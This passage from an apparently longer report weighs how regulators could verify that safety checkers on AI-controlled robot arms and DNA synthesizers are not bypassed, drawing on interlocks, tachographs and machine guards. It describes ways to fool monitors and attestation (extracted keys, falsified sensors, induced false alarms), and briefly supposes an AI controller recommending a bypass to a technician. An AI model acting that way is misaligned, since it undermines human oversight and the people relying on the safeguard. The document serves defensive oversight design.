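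- In the standard test, the interlock asks for a service after 30 days. If nobody has serviced it seven days later, it stops the car from starting.

The service centre downloads the log, so on that schedule a bypass could go unnoticed for about five weeks. The specifications are voluntary, though many states have included them in their certification rules.

The Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Evaluation of the Washington State Ignition Interlock Pilot Program 2009* (2014) used these logs to study drivers who had an interlock fitted in 2009. Of 11,202 drivers with complete records, 2,350 (21%) had tampered at least once, and those drivers averaged 11.6 attempts each. Tampering included false breath samples, other people's breath and interference with the wiring. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how many people drove drunk as a result, and they omit any bypass the logs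 didn't record.

More people avoided the interlock altogether. The state required 23,117 installations that year, and vendors reported 12,957, or 56%. Of the drivers who had one, 8.2% tried to start the car fewer than ten times a month, compared with an average of 98. Some of them were probably driving another car. These figures suggest that of every 100 people who were supposed to have an interlock, about 56 had one and 51 used it regularly. The other 49 were not necessarily all evading the requirement, since some may have had no car or stopped driving.

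Interlocks worked when people used them. Fulkerson (2009), in *Ignition Interlock Monthly Data Reports*, found that they had at least once stopped 44.6% of users in an Arkansas sample from driving while legally drunk. In Washington, people with a second offence were 26% less likely to reoffend within two years if they had an interlock, and people with three or more were 28% less likely. First offenders showed no difference, but nearly a third of them had the device removed within four months. The comparison is also weak, because drivers who fitted an interlock probably differed in other ways from those who ignored the order.

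Washington's main response was to change the rule for removing the interlock. Since 2011, a driver has had to keep it until the vendor certifies four months without a start attempt at a blood alcohol level of 0.04 or higher, a missed or failed test, or a missed service. The Governors Highway Safety Association (2023) counted 33 states and the District of Columbia with laws that extend the interlock period after violations, which gives drivers who want the device removed a reason not to tamper with it. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study finds ignition interlock compliance-based removal laws help reduce drunk driving* reports the association's finding that such laws can help reduce repeat offences.

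Newer interlocks also have cameras that record who gave the sample. The Washington commission expected cameras to reduce tampering but had no figures to confirm it.

### Tachographs in trucks

A tachograph records when a truck is moving and who is driving, so that officials can enforce the EU's limits on driving time, but it can't stop the truck. Its motion sensor, usually at the gearbox, sends encrypted signals along a cable to a recorder in the cab, where the driver inserts a personal smart card. An approved workshop installs the equipment and seals the joint between the sensor and the gearbox, so that an inspector can see whether someone has removed the sensor.

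The workshop also pairs the sensor with the recorder, which then accepts signals only from that sensor. The EU's technical specification splits the master key for this step in two:

K = K_recorder ⊕ K_workshop

Recorders hold one part of the key for pairing a sensor, and the smart cards of approved workshops hold the other. A truck's owner can therefore buy a second sensor but can't pair it without a workshop's card. The arm's designer could split the key for pairing a new drive with the checker in the same way.

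The figures suggest that pairing moved the fraud elsewhere. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) reports about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks during 2007 and 2008, or about 3%. British authorities informally reported fraud or manipulation in 10–20% of their checks. Officers may pick out trucks that look suspicious, so neither figure describes the whole fleet.

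European police and inspection bodies estimated that about 40% of tachograph fraud involved driver cards, for example when a driver used someone else's. Interference with the sensor's signal made up about 30% of tachograph offences. That would mean sensor interference occurs in roughly 1% of roadside checks, but the true rate is probably higher because the sensor is hard to reach and officers have trouble seeing tampering.

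The seals on tachographs were a weak point. The EU had set no minimum standard, so their quality varied widely between countries, and people could buy fakes online. An estimated 30% of the workshops that serviced the older analogue tachographs had been involved in fraud. The authorities tried to exclude them when approving workshops for digital tachographs, but inspectors still doubted some of those approved.

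In 2009 the Commission changed the specification to make the sensor harder to tamper with and to require the recorder to check the sensor against at least one independent source of motion data, such as satellite positioning. If the sensor indicates that the truck is parked while its position is changing, the recorder can log a conflict. Someone who wants to hide a journey now has to falsify two sources so that they agree. An independent motion sensor on the arm's elbow would serve the same purpose.

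A 2014 regulation added a short-range radio link to "smart" tachographs, which lets a roadside officer query them as the truck drives past. According to trans.info's *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries*, the first generation can send 19 items, including the last attempted security breach, the longest power interruption, sensor faults and conflicts in the motion data. All of these would be useful in a report from the arm.

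The European Commission's *Remote Communication Function* (2016) says the radio link is "intended to serve only as a pre-filter" for choosing vehicles and does not replace a formal inspection. The European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* describes inspectors using it this way. During a week of checks in November 2025, which covered 13 countries according to trans.info, inspectors used radio readers to select trucks for a thorough examination.

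It is too early to know whether these changes have reduced fraud. Trucks in international transport with a first-version smart tachograph had until 18 August 2025 to replace it with the second version, according to EU Reporter. The latest EU-wide figures predate that deadline. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024) reports that recording-equipment offences rose from 9% of 2.25 million offences in 2019–20 to 12% of 3.03 million in 2021–22, or from about 1.9 to 3.3 per thousand working days checked. More drivers may have been cheating, or officials may have become better at catching them. Officials visited 44% more companies in the later period, and they find more offences per day of records on company visits than in roadside checks.

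### Guards on factory machines

An interlocked guard is a door or cover with a switch that stops the machine when someone opens it. People usually defeat one by making the switch behave as though the guard were closed. Feedback circuits like those in the motor drive can't detect this, because they check only whether the machine responded to the switch.

German accident insurers noticed that many serious accidents involved defeated guards, but their statistics didn't record the cause. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes the study that followed, which surveyed people in metalworking and examined about 200 machines in detail. In the full report from HVBG, then the insurers' federation, the 940 respondents estimated that almost 37% of guards were defeated, either permanently or for particular jobs. Company safety specialists estimated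 just under a third. Of the reasons given, 43% concerned time: working faster, pressure to perform, or higher output.

According to DGUV, the federation's successor, most of the manipulated machines were recent and carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. In some cases the supplier had explained how to defeat the guard and provided the tools.

The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022, this time in all industries. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports that the 839 participants, most of them safety professionals, estimated that guards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. The result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 37%, which counted guards instead of machines and covered only metalworking. But 57% of respondents thought that manipulation had declined over the previous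 decade, while 18.5% thought it had increased.

The survey also asked when and where people defeat guards:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which tasks lead to it most often? | Finding and clearing faults (63.3% of respondents), setting up (52.1%), repair and maintenance (51.1%) |
| Which devices do people defeat often or constantly? | Movable guards such as doors (45.4%), fixed guards such as fences (32.1%), devices without a barrier such as light curtains (14.9%) |
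| Has a supervisor ever known about it? | Yes (50.8%) |
| Have the manufacturer's own staff done it on site? | Yes (21.3%) |

The insurers say the figure for light curtains is low because these devices usually get in the way of work less. People defeat guards when a job is slow, awkward or impossible with the guard in place, and clearing a fault often means watching the machine move at close range.

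Under ISO 14119, the international standard for these switches, the designer therefore first asks, for each task and operating mode, whether defeating the guard would make the work easier or faster. If it would, the best remedy is to change the machine, perhaps by adding a slow mode in which a technician can safely work with the guard open. If some motive to defeat the guard remains, the designer makes the switch harder to defeat, for example by hiding it, putting it out of reach or fastening it so that ordinary tools can't remove it.

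Another option is a coded switch, which responds only to an actuator (here, the matching piece on the door) with the right code. The standard has three coding levels: up to 9 different codes, 10 to 1,000, and more than 1,000. A spare actuator picked at random has at least a one-in-nine chance of working at the lowest level and less than a one-in-1,000 chance at the highest.

Coding does little to prevent bypassing if the factory keeps a matching spare within reach. A 2005 draft amendment to EN 1088, the standard that ISO 14119 replaced, therefore added spare actuators and spare keys to the readily available objects that a designer has to consider, along with screwdrivers and pliers. ISO 14119 also includes them. The arm's regulator would similarly need to control spare checkers and paired drives.

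### The EU Machinery Regulation

EU law has long required that guards not be easy to bypass. Regulation 2023/1230, the successor to the Machinery Directive, adds a duty to keep evidence. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date set by a correction published in 2023.

The regulation's section on "Protection against corruption" requires a machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not. The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easily accessible at all times. A separate rule requires it to log interventions and the versions of safety software installed after sale, and to keep these records for five years after each upload. National authorities can request the log to check that the machine complies.

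The hardware duty is narrower. It covers only components that transmit signals or data and are relevant to connecting to or accessing software critical for compliance. A service port on the arm's checker would clearly qualify. The wire from the checker to the motor drive might qualify if the drive's software counts as critical, but the power cable from the drive to the elbow almost certainly wouldn't. A factory's records could therefore include every firmware update without showing that someone had run the motor from another drive.

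The regulation doesn't require the machine to send this evidence to anyone. Manufacturers who already have to keep the log could use it to produce signed remote reports, which may take little extra work.

### Which countermeasures made a difference

Nobody has run a controlled comparison of these countermeasures, and most of the figures cover only a single point in time.

The strongest evidence is for removing the motive. In companies where a supervisor had tolerated a defeated guard at least once, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% in companies that did not tolerate it. For permanent defeats, the figures were 10.9% and 5.7%. The difference between light curtains and doors also supports this. But companies with lax supervisors pay less attention to the problem when they buy machines, so tolerance may not explain the whole difference, and defeated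 guards were still common in companies that did not tolerate them. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Otto, 2022), a summary of the survey, calls supervisors the best protection until convenient, tamper-proof guards are everywhere. This is a problem for the arm's regulator, because it doesn't trust the factory's management.

Sensing the effect reveals bypasses, but none of these sources shows that it reduces them. Washington has its 21% figure only because the interlocks kept a log. The commission also found that drivers who tampered more were more likely to reoffend, so the log helped identify who needed closer supervision. A regulator could likewise use records from the elbow's motion sensor to decide which factories to visit.

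Pairing and seals work only if the people allowed to undo them can be trusted. Fraudulent tachograph workshops and the machine makers' own technicians both had official reasons to handle the control. The arm's regulator should therefore also inspect the work of anyone who recalibrates the wire monitor or pairs a new drive.

In 2021–22, officials found 3.81 offences per 100 working days checked at company premises, compared with 2.11 when they stopped trucks at the roadside. They also checked more of each driver's history at company premises, about 67 working days on average instead of 19. But the offence rates cover offences of every kind, mostly too much driving or too little rest, and officials may have visited companies they already suspected. The figures support keeping long records and examining them on site, but they don't show how many defeated tachographs such a visit would find.

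Better hardware can't solve the problem of interlocks that are never installed. In Washington, 44% of required interlocks were never fitted, twice the share of users with any logged tampering. An unregistered arm likewise sends no suspicious reports, so the regulator needs sales and import records to find out which factories should be reporting.

### How an AI-run machine differs

Drivers and machine operators mostly bypass a control for a particular trip or task. The arm's owner would gain from a faster elbow during every hour of production, so a permanent bypass is more attractive. The owner can also pay a specialist to install it once, whereas a driver who gives an ignition interlock false breath samples needs a new sample for every test.

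An AI controller could unintentionally give owners another reason to bypass the checker. A controller that plans each movement afresh may propose unusual but harmless motions more often than a fixed program would, and the checker may wrongly reject some of them. An arm that moves once every two seconds makes 43,200 movements a day. If the checker wrongly rejects one command in 10,000, it stops the arm about four times a day, and a factory with 100 such arms has more than 400 stoppages a day. Clearing faults is already the most common reason for defeating a guard. Reducing false rejections while keeping the limits strict could therefore do as much as another seal to keep the checker in the path.

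Unlike an interlock or a tachograph, the controller might also recommend a bypass to a technician as the quickest way to restart the line, and the technician might believe it.

Enforcement would also be harder for robot arms and DNA synthesizers because they stay in private buildings. Trucks use public roads, where more than 60,000 EU control officers can stop them, and a car with an interlock has to visit a service centre. For devices in private buildings, the regulator would need a legal right to enter, or a rule that the checker stops approving commands if an independent technician hasn't serviced it recently. Like any expiry rule, the second option works only while the checker still controls the motor.

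The acceptable failure rate also depends on the machine. If 1% of trucks have a manipulated sensor, there are more tired drivers and some additional accidents, but road-safety policy can still succeed overall. If 1% of 10,000 synthesizers have a bypassed checker, someone could make a dangerous sequence on any of 100 machines, and one of them might be enough. The defeat rates of all three older controls would be far too high for a synthesizer.

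## What may a regulator conclude from a passed, failed or missing report?

How much a report should change a regulator's mind depends partly on how common bypasses are. Owners defeated the older controls on between a few per cent and more than a quarter of machines. Suppose bypasses are much rarer on robot arms, and owners have bypassed the checker on 100 of the 100,000 arms that have one, or one in a thousand.

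### Failed reports

Suppose also that each arm's report includes one check of its command wire by the impedance monitor described earlier. At room temperature the monitor's equal error rate was just under 0.06%, so take it to flag 0.06% of intact arms and miss 0.06% of bypassed ones:

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.0006 ≈ 60

true alarms = 100 × 0.9994 ≈ 100

About 62% of the alarms are then real. At 0.27%, the false-alarm rate when Xu and colleagues shook the board, there are about 270 false alarms, and only 27% of all alarms are real. The monitor still classifies 99.73% of the arms correctly, but nearly three in four of the owners it flags have done nothing wrong.

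These rates come from a test of six lines on a circuit board, so they only illustrate the arithmetic. They also don't apply to a bypass that leaves the monitored wire intact. If half of the 100 owners use such a bypass, running the elbow from a second drive, the monitor detects about 50 bypasses and still raises 60 false alarms.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for computer networks. His example network produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from break-ins. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless entry in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it misses nothing. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore such alarms. He also mentions old security lore that the time to get past an ordinary alarm system is during the working day, when staff are used to false alarms.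 An arm's owner could similarly try to cause false alarms by shaking or heating the cabinet for a few weeks before moving the wire.

Daily checks would produce about 1,800 false alarms a month. Rechecking a flagged arm may not help much, since an arm in a hot, vibrating hall will probably fail again.

An alarm is therefore a very good reason to inspect an arm, but weak grounds for a fine. Even at the 0.27% rate, inspecting all 370 flagged arms would find about 100 bypasses, while 370 random inspections would find fewer than one on average.

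A firmware hash never mismatches by chance, but a report can fail because the maker shipped an update before the regulator added it to its list. Every updated arm of that model would then fail at about the same time, a pattern that a single dishonest owner can't produce.

### What a pass adds

In this fleet, the odds that an arm is intact start at 999 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies those odds by P(pass | intact) / P(pass | bypassed). For an ordinary attestation report that ratio is 1, as explained earlier, so the odds remain 999 to 1 after a pass.

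If 99.9% of all arms are correctly connected, the same would be true of arms with a good report even if the report could not detect a bypass. Axelsson notes that when break-ins are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however bad the detector. The regulator should therefore ask how often a bypassed arm would produce a good report.

If half of all bypasses don't alter the command wire, a pass from the wire monitor doubles the odds that an arm is intact, to about 2,000 to 1. Roughly 50 bypassed arms remain among those that passed. Suppose the arm also passes a motion challenge that nearly every intact arm passes and one in ten bypassed arms can fake. If the two tests are independent, the odds rise to about 20,000 to 1.

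Independence here means that an owner who can fake one test is no more likely than other bypassing owners to be able to fake the other. A shared key breaks it. Say the checker signs both results, and 5% of owners who bypass it have extracted its key. Those owners pass everything, so the chance that a bypassed arm passes both tests is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10

instead of 0.05, and the odds reach only about 10,000 to 1. More tests signed with that key could never raise them above 20,000 to 1, because the 5% would pass those as well. A shared sensor does the same damage. Two tests that both read the elbow's encoder will both pass if the owner falsifies the encoder.

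Tests that tend to miss different bypasses can also miss fewer in combination than they would if their misses were independent. A monitor on the command wire would miss a second drive that leaves the wire untouched, but a sensor built into the elbow would probably register the extra motion. A cheap test that catches what the wire monitor misses may be worth more to the regulator than a very accurate one that catches only what the monitor already does.

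### When no report arrives

In the internet's reference architecture for remote attestation, the party relying on a report assumes by default that a device is not compliant. Birkholz and colleagues also let each policy decide when an old report has expired. This default suits a laptop that wants to join a network, since refusing it does little harm. Stopping a robot arm in the middle of a shift is more disruptive, and its report may be missing for many innocent reasons.

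Suppose that 100 of 100,000 arms are bypassed, and that on a given day 1% of intact arms and 20% of bypassed ones fail to report. Then 999 intact arms and 20 bypassed ones fail to report, so an arm with a missing report has about a 2% chance of being bypassed. If 300 arms in one district stop reporting in the same minute, a power cut is by far the most likely cause.

If a failed report leads to an inspection and a missing one leads only to a reminder, an owner whose device would fail will stop it from reporting. The regulator therefore has to treat repeated missing reports at least as severely as a failed one.

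EU fisheries law has a graded response that would suit the arm fairly well. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025), a fishing vessel whose tracking device fails must send its position by other means at least every four hours. After 12 hours without data, the authorities contact the master. In the text the European Commission adopted, the vessel may not leave port again until the device works, with exceptions for repairs. More than three such gaps in a calendar year lead to a thorough check of the device and an investigation into tampering. For boats under 12 metres, being out of network coverage doesn't count as a failure.

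Planned gaps in reporting also need a rule. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 404/2011* (2011) let a vessel switch off its tracker in port if it gave notice beforehand and its next report showed that it had not moved. A factory closing for a holiday could give the same notice, and a battery-powered motion sensor could later confirm that the elbow had stayed still.

### Permissions that expire

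A stricter approach is to let the machine work only while it has a recent permission, as in Srimokla and Petrie's design for offline DNA synthesizers. Each permission in that design covers a single DNA sequence. A permission for the arm would have to cover a period of time, during which anyone who had the arm could make it perform any movement within its limits.

Since an expired permission can't stop a bypassed arm, a network failure would stop only the owners who have not bypassed anything.

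In March 2026, for example, the alcohol interlock maker Intoxalock paused some of its systems after a cyberattack and could not complete the calibrations that its devices regularly need. Some customers' cars would not start. According to CT Mirror (2026), the company believed that 420 to 600 of its about 6,000 Connecticut customers had come due for calibration during the disruption. Four days after the attack, it began granting ten-day extensions. Nationally, the attack left thousands unable to drive, according to Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026).

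The attacker didn't have to touch any of the cars. A regulator's server would be a similar target, since blocking renewals for long enough could stop every compliant arm in the country. If 30-day permissions expire evenly through the month, an eight-day outage stops about 27,000 of 100,000 arms. Renewing each permission ten days early would prevent these stoppages without lengthening any permission.

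Stopping can also be dangerous. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars sent a surge of requests for confirmation that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the backlog caused delays that added to congestion, and that the company is updating the cars to act more decisively in an outage. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency crews.

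Wrongful stops also lead people to bypass the control. Hundreds of Porsches in Russia would not run in late 2025 after they lost contact with a satellite-linked alarm module. Some drivers restarted their cars by disabling or rebooting the module, according to an owners' club quoted in The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025). Technicians would have the same reason to bypass the control on an arm that stopped whenever the factory's internet connection failed.

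The right response to an expired permission therefore depends on the machine. A synthesizer can block its next run with little risk. The arm could drop to the slow fallback speed suggested earlier. A pump delivering a vital drug should probably keep running and raise an alarm.

### Random visits

Inspectors can find bypasses that no report reveals. As with surprise tests of the elbow's motion, n random visits find at least one bypass with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is now the share of machines with a bypass. If 1% are bypassed, 300 visits have about a 95% chance of finding one. In the fleet of 100,000 arms, where only 0.1% are bypassed, that chance is 26%. Raising it to 95% takes about 3,000 visits, which would find only three of the 100 bypassed arms on average. Random visits are good for estimating how common bypassing is and for deterring it, while alarms are better for finding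 particular arms. The regulator needs both, because the 50 bypasses that the wire monitor misses are all among the arms that pass.

Proposals for monitoring AI chips use the same reasoning. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calculates how many chips an inspector must sample in each period to catch a forbidden training run or a chip that someone has tampered with. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the violator, because each chip is then subject to more rounds of sampling. A permanent bypass on the arm is likewise subject to every round.

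Sampling works best when a serious violation needs many machines. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) assumes 2.5 billion AI chips and a violation that needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. For comparison, the paper estimates that the International Atomic Energy Agency examines about 140,000 items a year. But if a single bypassed synthesizer among 10,000 is enough to cause a disaster, the regulator would have to visit 9,000 of them for a 90% chance of finding it, and might as well inspect them all.

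An inspector at the arm can trace the motor cable from the elbow to the drive, look for a second drive or an occupied maintenance port, and check the gears against the registered ratio. The inspector can also have the controller request a forbidden speed and see whether the elbow stays still. Laboratory tests could settle whether the checker is what its maker says it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors test a few randomly selected chips to confirm that they implement the intended design.

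*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes replacing some visits with recalls. Officials would pick chips by serial number, ask for them back at short notice, perhaps lending replacements from a reserve, and investigate any that did not arrive. Applied to checkers, this could expose an owner who had sold one or broken into it. It would not show how the checker had been wired, because someone has to disconnect it before posting it.

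### Who holds the reference values

All these conclusions depend on the regulator comparing reports with the right values, so it matters who supplies those values. According to an abstract in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, they may come from manufacturers, distributors or device owners, but the owner would be a bad choice for the arm.

Firmware hashes are fairly easy to manage, since one value serves every arm of a model and the maker can publish it. A wire's fingerprint differs for every arm, and someone has to record it after installation, in the owner's building. Xu and colleagues would store it in the devices at either end of the wire. The regulator should also keep a copy, or at least a hash, so that an unauthorised recalibration shows up as a mismatch. Two people should have to approve any change to the regulator's records, since a bribed official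 with sole access could make a bypassed arm pass.

### What the reports reveal about the owner

The evidence that would help the regulator most also reveals the most about the factory. A log of approved commands and measured motion shows when the factory runs, how much it makes and perhaps its production methods. An intruder could use the firmware versions to choose which known weaknesses to try.

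*Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann, 2026), a working draft, considers verifiers that use attestation to extract more information than they need. It proposes that devices keep a list of trusted verifiers and encrypt sensitive evidence so that only those verifiers can read it. Whoever acts on the result would receive as little as possible, such as "baseline satisfied" and a date.

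An independent laboratory could hold the raw evidence and tell the permit office only whether arm 12 passed. The checker itself could also compare commands with motion and send only the largest difference. That would keep production data in the factory, but the regulator could no longer repeat the comparison. Attestation schemes that hide which device sent the report would protect the owner further, but they are unsuitable here because the regulator has to know which arm it is judging.

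Ordinary hashes do not fully hide the gene sequences in a regulator's record of approved synthesizer runs. Anyone who obtains the record and suspects that a laboratory is working on a particular gene can hash that sequence and look for a match. The record therefore needs limits on storage and use as well as cryptography. The 2011 fisheries regulation required authorities to keep vessel positions for at least three years, use them only for official purposes and protect them from unauthorised access. A regulator of arms or synthesizers would also need to delete its records after a maximum period.
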